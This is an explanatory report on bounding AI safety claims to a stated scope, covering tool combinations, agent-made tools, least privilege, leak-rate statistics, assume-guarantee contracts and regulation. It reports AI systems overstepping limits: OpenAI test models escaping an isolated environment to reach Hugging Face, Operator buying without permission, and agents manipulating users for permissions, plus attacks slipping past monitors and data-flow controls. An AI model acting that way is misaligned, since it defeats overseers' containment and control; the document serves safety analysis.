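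It may be possible to predict behaviour from a model's internals instead. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning. The method could help a developer decide where to look, but somebody still has to think of the out-of-scope questions to test.

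If the larger experiment showed that refill scores predict answers on doses well but answers on other subjects badly, the pharmacy chain could widen its claim a little, but would need direct tests or a firm boundary for the other subjects. If it showed that refill scores predict competence but not refusals or conduct, a high score would mean only that customers are likely to get fluent answers to out-of-scope questions, and the chain would have to check separately whether those answers are safe.

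## Whether a system can gain tools its scope excludes

A safety case for an assistant that can act as well as talk may list the tools it can use. The pharmacy chain's might state that the assistant can read customer records and send email, and can do nothing else. Anyone can check that list against the software, but a safety claim is about results, and the list doesn't show what the assistant could bring about with those tools.

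An assistant that can both read customer records and send email can email one customer's prescriptions to another. A reviewer who approved the tools one at a time would miss this risk. Reading a record discloses nothing outside the company, because the contents go only to the assistant, and an assistant with no private information can't disclose any by email.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this "permission laundering". In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Every step is authorised, yet confidential salaries leave the company. They cite research that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real applications. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case with a database tool and a program that updates projects on the code-sharing site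 GitHub. Both tools passed vetting, and the security software intervened only when an agent used one after the other.

Suppose the chain also lets the assistant run code to calculate refill dates. A program can search files, change their format and open network connections, so the assistant may be able to send information without the email tool. What it can do now depends on the access rights of the account that runs the code and on the machine's network connection, and neither is on the tool list. The list still limits its access to services that check who is calling, such as a refill system with its own password, provided the code can't read the password.

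*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single tool can cover many kinds of work. Its agent acts only by typing commands into a terminal, but it browses websites, operates desktop programs and designs mechanical parts. On 200 long web tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time with this set-up, compared with 33.5 per cent when it worked through the screen as a person would.

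### Reachable effects

A system's reachable effects are everything it can bring about by combining the tools it may use, including any tools it can make or obtain with them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a way to compute something very close to this. An engineer writes down a set A of what the system can do at the start, and a list of rules. Each rule states what the system must have at the same time and what it can do as a result. The engineer applies every rule whose requirements are met, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of A, written cl(A).

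The pharmacy example needs only one rule, that reading records and sending email together allow disclosure.

- cl({read records}) = {read records}
- cl({send email}) = {send email}
- cl({read records, send email}) = {read records, send email, disclose records}

When disclosure is forbidden, two tools can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Spera proves that the smallest such case has three items and one rule, and concedes that security researchers have studied the underlying problem for decades. For example, *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports that researchers have checked 13 million pairs of Android apps for risks in how the apps communicate.

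In the other direction the logic is reassuring. Any subset of a safe set is also safe, so taking a tool away never makes a forbidden effect reachable. (This ignores tools that prevent harm. A pharmacy assistant that can't call a pharmacist may be more dangerous than one that can.)

A closure can be much larger than the set of abilities it starts from. In Spera's example, a travel assistant that starts with two abilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile, can reach twelve, including booking flights and selling insurance. Spera also examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed two or more earlier abilities together. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure shows that such combinations are common, but not that they are often dangerous. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent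 on the method.

A computer can quickly work out the closure of a set of tools, meaning everything a system could gain by using them. But somebody has to write the rules for what each tool can do, and the closure will leave out any effect the rules miss. This is manageable for a short list of simple tools. Once the system can run code, nobody can list every program it might write, so the engineer has to assume that it can do anything its account and network access allow.

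The scope premise therefore has to cover the effects the assistant can have. The premise "The assistant uses only these two tools" can remain true even while the assistant emails out a thousand prescriptions, whereas "No customer's record reaches another person" would be false after the first one.

### Tools that agents write

An agent can exceed its list of tools by combining the ones it was given or by writing new ones. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early example of an agent writing its own tools, in which the agent used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft. It wrote each new skill as code and stored it in a library, from which it could build more complex skills.

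More recent agents do this in practical work. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a programming agent only a command line and told it that it could write its own tools. After every step, a message prompted it to consider whether a new tool would help. On 50 software problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made an average of 3.28 tools per problem and solved 76 per cent, compared with 62 per cent without tool-making. That is a difference of only seven problems, but on the full set of 500 the same model improved from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent. Some of the tools were highly specialised. For example, while repairing software that handled library catalogue records, the agent made a tool to display those records in a readable form.

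Weaker models did not benefit from tool-making. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44 to 14 per cent because it failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A pharmacy that found tool-making harmless in tests with a small model would learn little from them about a larger replacement.

When Lu and colleagues' agent ran on frontier models, it also wrote its own programs during a task and reused them as tools later in the same task.

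But a more capable model isn't always more inclined to make tools. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) devised a game in which a model has to open a set of locked doors with a limited number of actions. It can search for the keys one by one, or combine two objects into a machine that produces them. The model isn't told that the machine is worth building. Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku, mainly because it was less likely to try the right combination once it held the parts.

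This is an artificial game with meaningless labels for the objects, so it may not predict behaviour in an office. It does show that an agent can have an ability it isn't inclined to use. If an agent made no tools during a safety test, that may be because nobody suggested it, and a customer or a later version of the instructions could.

A script that a system writes for itself runs with the access rights of the account that starts it, so writing one doesn't open a database that account can't access. If the engineer has already assumed that code execution can do whatever the account allows, a new script adds nothing to what the system can do. It invalidates a safety case only if the case relied on a list of tools.

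### Tools that agents find

Connecting to a new service differs from writing a script because the service can let a system do things it otherwise couldn't. An assistant that connects to a payment service can spend money, which no script could do without an account.

Agents usually make such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside programs. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) presents a system in which a model detects that it lacks a tool, outputs a description of the one it needs and receives the closest match from a catalogue of 2,797 tools on 308 servers. In a separate test with 48 tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected the right one 95.2 per cent of the time with this method and 69.2 per cent when all the descriptions were in its prompt. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same either way, so the main benefit with a strong model was a prompt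 about 98 per cent shorter.

These tests measured whether the model could find the right tool, not whether it could get one that its operator had withheld. Whoever compiles the catalogue still decides which tools it contains, but a pharmacy that let its assistant request any tool in it would in effect have approved all 2,797, and every combination of them.

Alita, another agent from 2025, has a less definite limit. Fei and colleagues explain that it searches the web for code, downloads it, sets up the software it needs and runs it. *Phronix* (2026) reports that Alita turns open-source code into reusable MCP servers, and that it answered 75.15 per cent of questions correctly on the first attempt on GAIA, a test for general assistants. That score alone doesn't show how much the new tools contributed. Fei and colleagues suggest combining the two systems, so that an agent would first look for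 an existing tool, build one if it found none, and then register the new tool for others to use. An agent could then gain tools that a different agent had built.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that newly created tools may make an agent more brittle unless someone validates and documents them. A safety case would require this before the agent used each new tool, since its reviewers could not have seen tools that did not yet exist.

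### Tools that people grant

Users and developers can give a system tools that its scope excludes. The pharmacy's staff may connect the assistant to the delivery company's software because customers keep asking where their parcels are. Nobody has to deceive the staff for this to happen, and their decision may be sensible.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research warn that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting additional affordances (resources and opportunities to act) or permissions (rules on using them). They present this as plausible, not as something that has happened, but systems like MCP-Zero already instruct a model to ask for tools it lacks. If a person has to approve each request, the decision will depend partly on how well the model explains the request, and a busy employee may approve the twentieth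 one without reading it.

The playbook is about losing control of AI systems, meaning events much more serious than a misdirected email. It concentrates on what surrounds a model because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could cause such an event, which smaller abilities make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. A company can act on three things it controls before these questions are settled.

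Deployment context comes first, and includes both what a system is used for and where. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the army choose targets. Stix and colleagues ask developers to decide whether the context is a high-stakes one, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and to look for failures that could spread to connected systems. They would reject some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

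The developer asks whether the task needs each affordance and considers every action that affordance could make possible. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, for instance, may be able to give itself more computing power or wider access rights. The developer then restricts permissions to the minimum the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Permission to run arbitrary code needs particular care because a system that has it can act without its overseer's knowledge.

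Stix and colleagues expect their framework to become less effective. Companies will want to give capable systems more access because access makes those systems more useful, and a sufficiently advanced system might get around the restrictions by itself.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, organise their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework around capabilities instead. They use the word to mean actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, which Sharkey and colleagues would call contextual capabilities, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The framework's list includes running code, making business transactions, managing files and sending official communications.

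Khoo and colleagues argue that rules about named tools are too detailed and soon go out of date. Several search tools do the same job, while one connection to GitHub lets an agent do many different things; Fei and colleagues count 26 tools on GitHub's MCP server. Under Khoo and colleagues' framework, the pharmacy could change its email provider without a new assessment, but adding code execution would require stricter controls. One of their examples of a capability is altering an agent's permissions, which would let an agent extend its own list of tools.

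Khoo and colleagues' framework gives more guidance on which controls to apply, whereas the playbook is more useful for considering whether a system should have some access at all. Neither replaces an analysis of how capabilities combine. Khoo and colleagues trace each risk in their register to one element of the system, such as a component or a capability. An assessor who reviewed file management and then official communications could easily miss a disclosure that requires both capabilities.

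### What "no internet access" can mean

A common premise in restricted safety claims is that the system has no internet access. It can mean at least three things.

| Meaning | What makes it true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no browsing tool | The list of tools | Another tool, such as code execution, opens a connection |
| The assistant's machine has no route to the internet | Network settings | The settings have a flaw, or somebody changes them |
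| Nothing the assistant produces takes effect on the internet | Control over everyone and everything that uses its output | An employee runs its script on a connected computer |

Only the third claim would rule out harm over the internet, and it is by far the hardest to establish. Most safety cases could probably support the second, at least for a weak model. But in July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

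The incident shows that a developer can't treat isolation as a fixed fact about the surroundings, like the absence of junctions on a motorway, though one incident doesn't show how often such failures will happen. Isolation holds only if the model can't defeat it or doesn't try. A premise about affordances therefore includes a claim about capabilities or behaviour, and the developer needs evidence for that claim too. This weakens the playbook's main attraction, that it largely avoids questions about capabilities. The extra claim may be easy to support for the pharmacy's refill assistant, but it may be the hardest part of the safety case for a model that finds unknown software flaws.

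Maundrill reports that OpenAI paused some work with models that could run code or access the internet, then isolated the workloads and their networks more strictly and introduced continuous security testing.

### Limiting effects instead of tools

Defenders of restricted claims can accept most of this and reply that the pharmacy drew its boundary badly. They would give the system less access, enforce the limits outside the model, and base the safety claim on the system's effects.

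Under least privilege, the assistant would look up only the logged-in customer's refill date instead of reading whole records, and it would send one of a few fixed messages to the address on file instead of writing free-form email. Together, the two tools could then do little more than tell customers about their own refills. To show that the assistant has only the permissions it needs, the chain could remove each one in turn and repeat its in-scope tests. If the assistant still does its job without a permission, it doesn't need it. The chain also has to work out what effects the assistant could have with the remaining permissions, because a necessary permission can still be dangerous.

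Enforcement outside the model matters because trained or written rules can fail. Stix and colleagues mention Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. A payment system that required the user's confirmation would have stopped the sale whatever the agent did.

Jiang and colleagues' system, ChainCaps, applies the same idea to combinations of tools. A program between the agent and its tools attaches to each piece of data a list of places where it may go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them may go:

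B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here B(x₁) to B(xₖ) are the lists for the inputs, Pass(t) is a limit declared for the tool, and B(y) is the list for the output. A customer's record may go to the pharmacist's screen, while the shop's opening hours may go to the screen or into an email. A summary of both may go only to the screen, so the program blocks any attempt to email it. Rewording the record doesn't remove the restrictions, because they carry over to the new text.

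Jiang and colleagues tested this with five models on 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks. Without the program, 25 to 68 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, at most 4.8 per cent succeeded, and the models still completed 96 to 100 per cent of the legitimate tasks. The program can't determine which of the things a model has read influenced the model's next sentence, so it applies the restrictions of all of them. As a result, it wrongly blocked 45 per cent of harder legitimate tasks, or 20 per cent when it started afresh for each task.

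The remaining attacks succeeded through scripts and command lines, where data can move without passing through the program. A developer who relies on outside enforcement therefore needs evidence that every route to a harmful effect passes through the point of control, and that a capable attacker, including the model itself, can't bypass it or change its settings. Code execution makes it much harder to show that every route is covered.

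A claim about effects, such as "no confidential record leaves the company", also depends on correct information about every tool. ChainCaps needs a declaration of what each tool reads and where the results may go. In one test, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the declarations, but only 27.3 per cent of attacks with naive ones.

*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) shows that even a good blocking rate can mislead. In its simulated catalogues, 30 per cent of the tools read confidential data, and each of those tools' declarations had an 8 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that let the data out.

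| Tools in the catalogue | Attacks blocked | Catalogues with at least one open path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 71% |
| 200 | 92% | 99% |

If M declarations are independent and each is wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one open path is 1 − (1 − p)^M. The same formula applied to people who might leak access to a restricted model. The largest catalogue here has 60 confidential sources, so the error rate would have to be under one in a thousand to keep that chance below 5 per cent.

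In practice, mistakes cluster by author. When Karunanithi had fifteen AI models write declarations, some made many errors and others made none. A 200-tool catalogue written by one such author is therefore statistically closer to five independent decisions than to 60. At the same error rate, this lowers the chance of an open path to about 35 per cent, but a catalogue with one mistake tends to have many. In a test on 114 real tools, the models' declarations blocked 89 per cent of attacks, but 9 of the 15 catalogues had an open path. Three frontier models made no such mistake in 57 decisions when they were given the company's policy, so careful authors can probably do much better than the average.

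An open path leads to a disclosure only if an agent or an attacker uses it. But a company that claims no record can leave has to test every confidential source and report whether any path is open, because an average result across attacks doesn't support that claim.

The pharmacy could meet most of these demands, because refills need few tools and no code execution. A company that sells a programming agent can't remove code execution, so its claim about effects has to rest on restrictions on the machine and network where the code runs, and on evidence that the agent can't bypass them.

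## Whether a boundary can be shown to hold as conditions change

The operator of a programming agent can test whether the agent can escape its machine, but the result applies to the current model, network settings and users. All of these will change, often without anyone thinking about the safety claim. A developer who limits a safety claim to a stated deployment therefore has to show that the boundary holds now and explain how people would find out if it stopped holding.

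### The whole argument

A complete restricted claim needs six supporting claims. The pharmacy chain could make them like this.

1. Anyone can check the boundary. Two people who read the same chat log should agree on whether the session stayed inside the scope. "Non-clinical" fails this test. The chain could write instead that a session leaves the scope when the assistant answers a question about anything except opening hours, delivery or the refill of an existing prescription. Passing such a question to a pharmacist would not count as leaving the scope, and an order for the wrong dose would count as a failure inside it.
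2. Sessions inside the boundary are safe enough. The chain sets a limit, say one harmful session in a million, and tests refills for customers with many prescriptions as well as simple ones.
3. The leak rate is low. The chain measures it on real sessions and reports an upper bound as well as a best guess.
4. Sessions that leak do limited harm. Testers ask about doses on purpose, and pharmacists judge how many of the answers could hurt someone.
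5. Somebody notices exits soon enough to act on them.
6. The claim lapses on a stated date or after stated events, and a named person must then switch the assistant off or cut it back to something simpler.

The first four claims supply the numbers for the risk formula, and the last two keep those numbers up to date. Tesla's manuals set a boundary for Autopilot that was partly easy to check, but the cars did not enforce it, so a good first claim is worth little by itself.

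The sixth claim also depends on what people are allowed to do after a lapse. In Buhl and colleagues' account of safety cases, a system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Under that rule, the chain could not keep the assistant running while looking for new evidence.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the chain reviews n randomly chosen sessions and finds no exits. If the true leak rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the leak rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

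(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With the invented figures for the pharmacy, leaks did more harm than everything inside the scope once the leak rate passed one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that level takes about 30,000 sessions with no leaks, and more if reviewers find any.

| Exits found | Sessions needed to show a leak rate below 1 in 10,000 |
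|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

An assistant that beats the target can easily fail to produce a sample with no exits. If its true leak rate were one in 30,000, a third of the target, a sample of 30,000 sessions would contain at least one exit 63 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of no exits, the leak rate would need to be almost thirty times lower than the target.

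The reviewers also have to recognise exits. If they spot only four in five, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × n) and the chain needs 37,500 clean sessions.

Repeat customers make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the 30,000 sessions come from 3,000 customers with ten sessions each, and a customer who gets the assistant off topic once tends to do it again. If the correlation between one customer's sessions is 0.2, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The chain then has the equivalent of about 10,700 independent sessions, and its upper bound is nearly three in ten thousand.

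The same rule shows which of the six claims can be supported with little testing. Showing that fewer than one in-scope session in a million does harm takes three million harmless sessions, or 30 weeks of use for an assistant with 100,000 sessions a week. But showing that fewer than one leaked session in a thousand does harm takes only 3,000 harmless trials, which testers can run at any time. Reducing the out-of-scope harm rate to that level lowered the pharmacy's total risk by the same amount as reducing the leak rate to one in ten thousand, which takes ten times as many trials to show. However, testers have to ask the out-of-scope questions that customers would ask, in roughly the right proportions, and nobody has a list of those questions.

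Counting uneventful years can't support claims about catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk that high would take 30 million years without such an event. A developer making such a claim needs an argument about what the system can do or reach, and statistics can test only some of that argument's premises.

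### Users who look for exits

A random sample describes the customers the chain had while it was sampling. Somebody who wants free Python code from the assistant doesn't choose a phrasing at random. This person tries one prompt after another, builds on whatever comes closest to working and may post the result online, where others can copy it. If a is the share of sessions in which someone is searching for exits, q is the leak rate in those sessions and p is the leak rate in all others, then

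P(out) = (1 − a) × p + a × q

If half of the searching sessions succeed, the leak rate reaches one in ten thousand when only one session in 5,000 is a searching one, even if no ordinary customer ever gets past the boundary. The chain might have collected its 30,000 clean sessions in a month when nobody was searching, in which case even a sample that large provides no information about q, the success rate of searching sessions. The share of sessions that are searching, a, can also rise overnight, as it presumably did for Chipotle's ordering bot once people were sharing its coding answers.

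Estimating q requires people who are paid to search for an exit. Their result is better reported as effort than as a rate, for instance that five skilled testers found no exit in 200 hours. The two kinds of evidence can differ sharply, as when a METR tester found a way past monitors at Anthropic that had caught nearly every attack written by a model. A mathematical guarantee such as VALID's covers every prompt, so it doesn't depend on a search, but it is poorly suited to doses.

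The system itself can also search for a way past the boundary if it meets an obstacle, as OpenAI's models did when they left their test environment in July. Thousands of easy tasks that the models finished without needing to leave would have been poor evidence of what they would do when blocked.

### Guarantees that rest on assumptions

Most boundaries have several parts, and each part works only if others do. Engineers handle this with assume-guarantee reasoning. They write a contract for each component that states what it will deliver if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Then they check that each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumptions. When a supplier develops a braking controller before knowing which car it will go into, the supplier provides only part of the contract, and the carmaker has to complete it.

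*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents built on language models. In its example, a carer tells a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and disturb nobody during rest periods. The robot's plan passes through three layers of checks.

- The user layer examines the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during rest hours.
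- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether current conditions are within the operational design domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
- The functional layer works while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

If the three layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

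P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each of the three layers works 99 per cent of the time, the system is safe at least 97 per cent of the time. The formula adds up the three failure rates, so it holds whether or not the failures are independent. To keep total failures below one in ten thousand, each layer could fail at most once in 30,000 runs. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 90,000 trials of each layer without a failure.

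An exact version multiplies instead:

P(safe) = p_U × p_(O|U) × p_(F|O,U)

The second factor is the chance that the operational layer works given that the user layer worked, and the third is the chance that the functional layer works given that the other two worked. Engineers can estimate each factor from runs in which the earlier layers succeeded.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no single layer of checks could replace the three, because each uses information that becomes available at a different time. A filter at the planning stage, for example, has no information about a resident who will later walk into the corridor. A critic could reply that one program running from start to finish would eventually have all the information. Bensalem and colleagues answer that such a program would contain the same three stages in a less visible form, which makes their claim partly a matter of definition.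 The practical advice still holds, since separate stages are easier to test and audit. As suggestive evidence, they cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60 per cent for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4 per cent) than on safe content (68.4 per cent).

### Where the chain breaks

The pharmacy's chain of contracts might begin with the login, which should guarantee that the person typing holds the account. The assistant assumes this and guarantees that it will request only that person's refills. The refill system assumes that the request is genuine and guarantees the right drug and strength.

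Now a teenager opens the assistant on his mother's unlocked laptop. The assistant and the refill system both work exactly as specified, and he reads the names of her medicines. The assumption that the user is the account holder was false, so the guarantees that depend on it no longer apply. If 2 per cent of sessions come from someone other than the account holder, the chain can't guarantee safety in more than 98 per cent of sessions, however well the refill system performs or however much it is tested. The guidance unit on Ariane 5 failed in the same way, because its software was sound only for the velocities its designers had assumed.

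Bensalem and colleagues think this all-or-nothing logic suits language models badly. They propose "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. This requires measuring how far the actual situation is from the assumed one. Engineers can measure that distance for speeds and times, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for meaning.

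They also note that each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods, which assume independent trials, don't apply directly. When the model changes, the contracts may stay the same, but engineers have to estimate every probability again from new runs.

If several layers use the same language model, a single fault in it can make them all fail at once. The three-layer bound still holds, because failures that coincide affect fewer runs than the sum of the failure rates implies, so the sum is too pessimistic. But a shared fault matters a great deal when one layer serves as a backup for another. A pharmacy that uses the same model to answer questions and to screen the answers can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail, since a phrasing that produces a wrong answer may well cause the screening to fail too.

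### Keeping the argument up to date

According to Lee and colleagues, old evidence about an AI system can become invalid when the system is trained further, given new data, combined with another model or given access to more tools. Aircraft makers can freeze their software after certification, but a company that rents its AI model often can't, because the supplier may update the model without notice.

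Cârlan and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a dynamic safety case. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, developers link the argument's claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and software helps them revise the argument when the system's state changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case about cyberattacks. For the pharmacy, the indicators might look like this.

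| Assumption | Indicator | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has not changed the model | Answers to a fixed set of test questions, compared every night | The claim lapses until the chain has repeated its tests |
| Few sessions leave the scope | Exits in a random sample of logs | The assistant goes back to opening hours only |
| Few people are searching for exits | Share of requests that the filter blocks; mentions of the assistant online | Paid testers try the new prompts the same day |
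| Reviewers recognise exits | Share of planted exits that they catch | The chain corrects its leak rate and retrains reviewers |

An indicator gives warning sooner when reviewers read a larger sample. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 sessions a week, reviewers read 1,000 of them, and the leak rate jumps to one in a thousand. The reviewers can then expect to see one leak a week, with a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first week. They need three weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. By then about 300 sessions have leaked, and at the earlier rate of one harmful session per hundred leaks, about three have done harm. Reading 10,000 sessions a week would shorten the delay to about two days.

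An ordinary 95 per cent bound is valid for only one look at the data, so a company that checks every week will eventually get a misleadingly good result by chance. Bensalem and colleagues point to "anytime-valid" methods, whose bounds stay correct under continuous data collection but are wider.

The architecture can also restrict a system without shutting it down. Its operational layer sets a level of autonomy, a list of permitted tools and a maximum time before the next check, and it tightens these limits as conditions get worse. A pharmacy that could restrict its service to opening hours within a minute would probably let its safety claim lapse more readily than one that could only close the service.

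A safety case can be updated without showing that the system is still safe. Lee and colleagues describe an inference that a new model is safe because it matches or beats its predecessors on safety benchmarks, and those predecessors ran without trouble for a year. They warn that this reasoning is only as good as the benchmarks' coverage of real conditions. A pharmacy that relied on it would learn almost nothing about leaks, since the benchmarks would not include its customers.

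### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI applied similar ideas to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

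The guidelines followed a summer in which OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The pause came after the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. A model has a scope even before it has customers, because during training it is supposed to stay in an isolated environment.

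*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation covers training for good behaviour, containment and live monitoring. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is sound.

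Two of the rules concern lapses. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company is to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. The first rule is stronger because nobody has to decide to stop an expensive run. The second depends on staff recognising that a flaw undermines the safety case and being willing to say so. OpenAI tries to encourage this by making senior leaders answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews. According to the paper, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

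Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such procedures would stop a dangerous model. Westover discusses a stricter scheme, in which outside auditors could halt development if a company's argument did not convince them. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover also objects that a company which stops only when danger is close assumes it can stop in time, and that a rule about deployments does not prevent theft of the methods behind a model. As a stopgap, Westover prefers fixed limits, such as a six-month wait before developers may use a new model for AI research.

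This criticism is stronger against OpenAI's guidelines than against the scheme Westover had in mind, because OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes. It applies much less to the pharmacy, where the harms are small and frequent enough to count. Anyone can check whether a fixed wait was observed, but its length doesn't depend on what a particular model can do.

### How the law treats a change of scope

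Under the EU's AI Act, a system's scope is its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

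A company can also take on a provider's duties by repurposing someone else's product. If a European pharmacy began advertising dosing advice from an assistant built for refills, the software would probably become a medical device and a high-risk system, and the pharmacy would become its provider. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

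These definitions depend on what the provider writes. If the pharmacy's customers start asking about doses and the assistant answers, its intended purpose stays the same. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse would cover such leaks, but it applies to high-risk systems, and a refill assistant probably isn't one. So the law may not require anyone to examine the leak, because the company described its product narrowly.

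A general-purpose model has no single purpose that could change, and the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, uses different triggers. A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's most serious risks are acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reason to believe that something, such as new tools, stronger capabilities or a serious incident, has materially undermined that explanation. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Of these rules, this comes closest to the sixth claim. OpenAI's framework for complying with the code and with California's law covers its released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight.

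Since December 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the modifications it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application. The modifications must keep the device within its intended use. Under a plan, a company could retrain a sepsis detector on data from more hospitals, but it could not turn the detector into a program that recommends treatment.

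This is a good model for planned upgrades, because the company has to commit to a test before it knows the result. It doesn't help with a supplier's unannounced upgrades or with changes in what users do. Under a 2021 FDA rule, a maker's knowledge that health-care providers use its device for something else does not by itself change the intended use.

### Limits written into a contract

Suppliers of AI models usually state in their terms what customers may not do. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how well a supplier can enforce such terms against a powerful customer.

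Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted a contract that permitted any lawful use. It said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but that the law and the military, not a private supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from scattered data that the government can legally buy.

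Anthropic had not given in by the department's deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, which it would enforce partly by running its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards in place and cleared staff involved. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during the case.

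Each side had a reasonable point. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how an army fights, and a ministry can't easily plan an operation if a supplier may object partway through. But a supplier that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task, just as a maker of braking controllers would.

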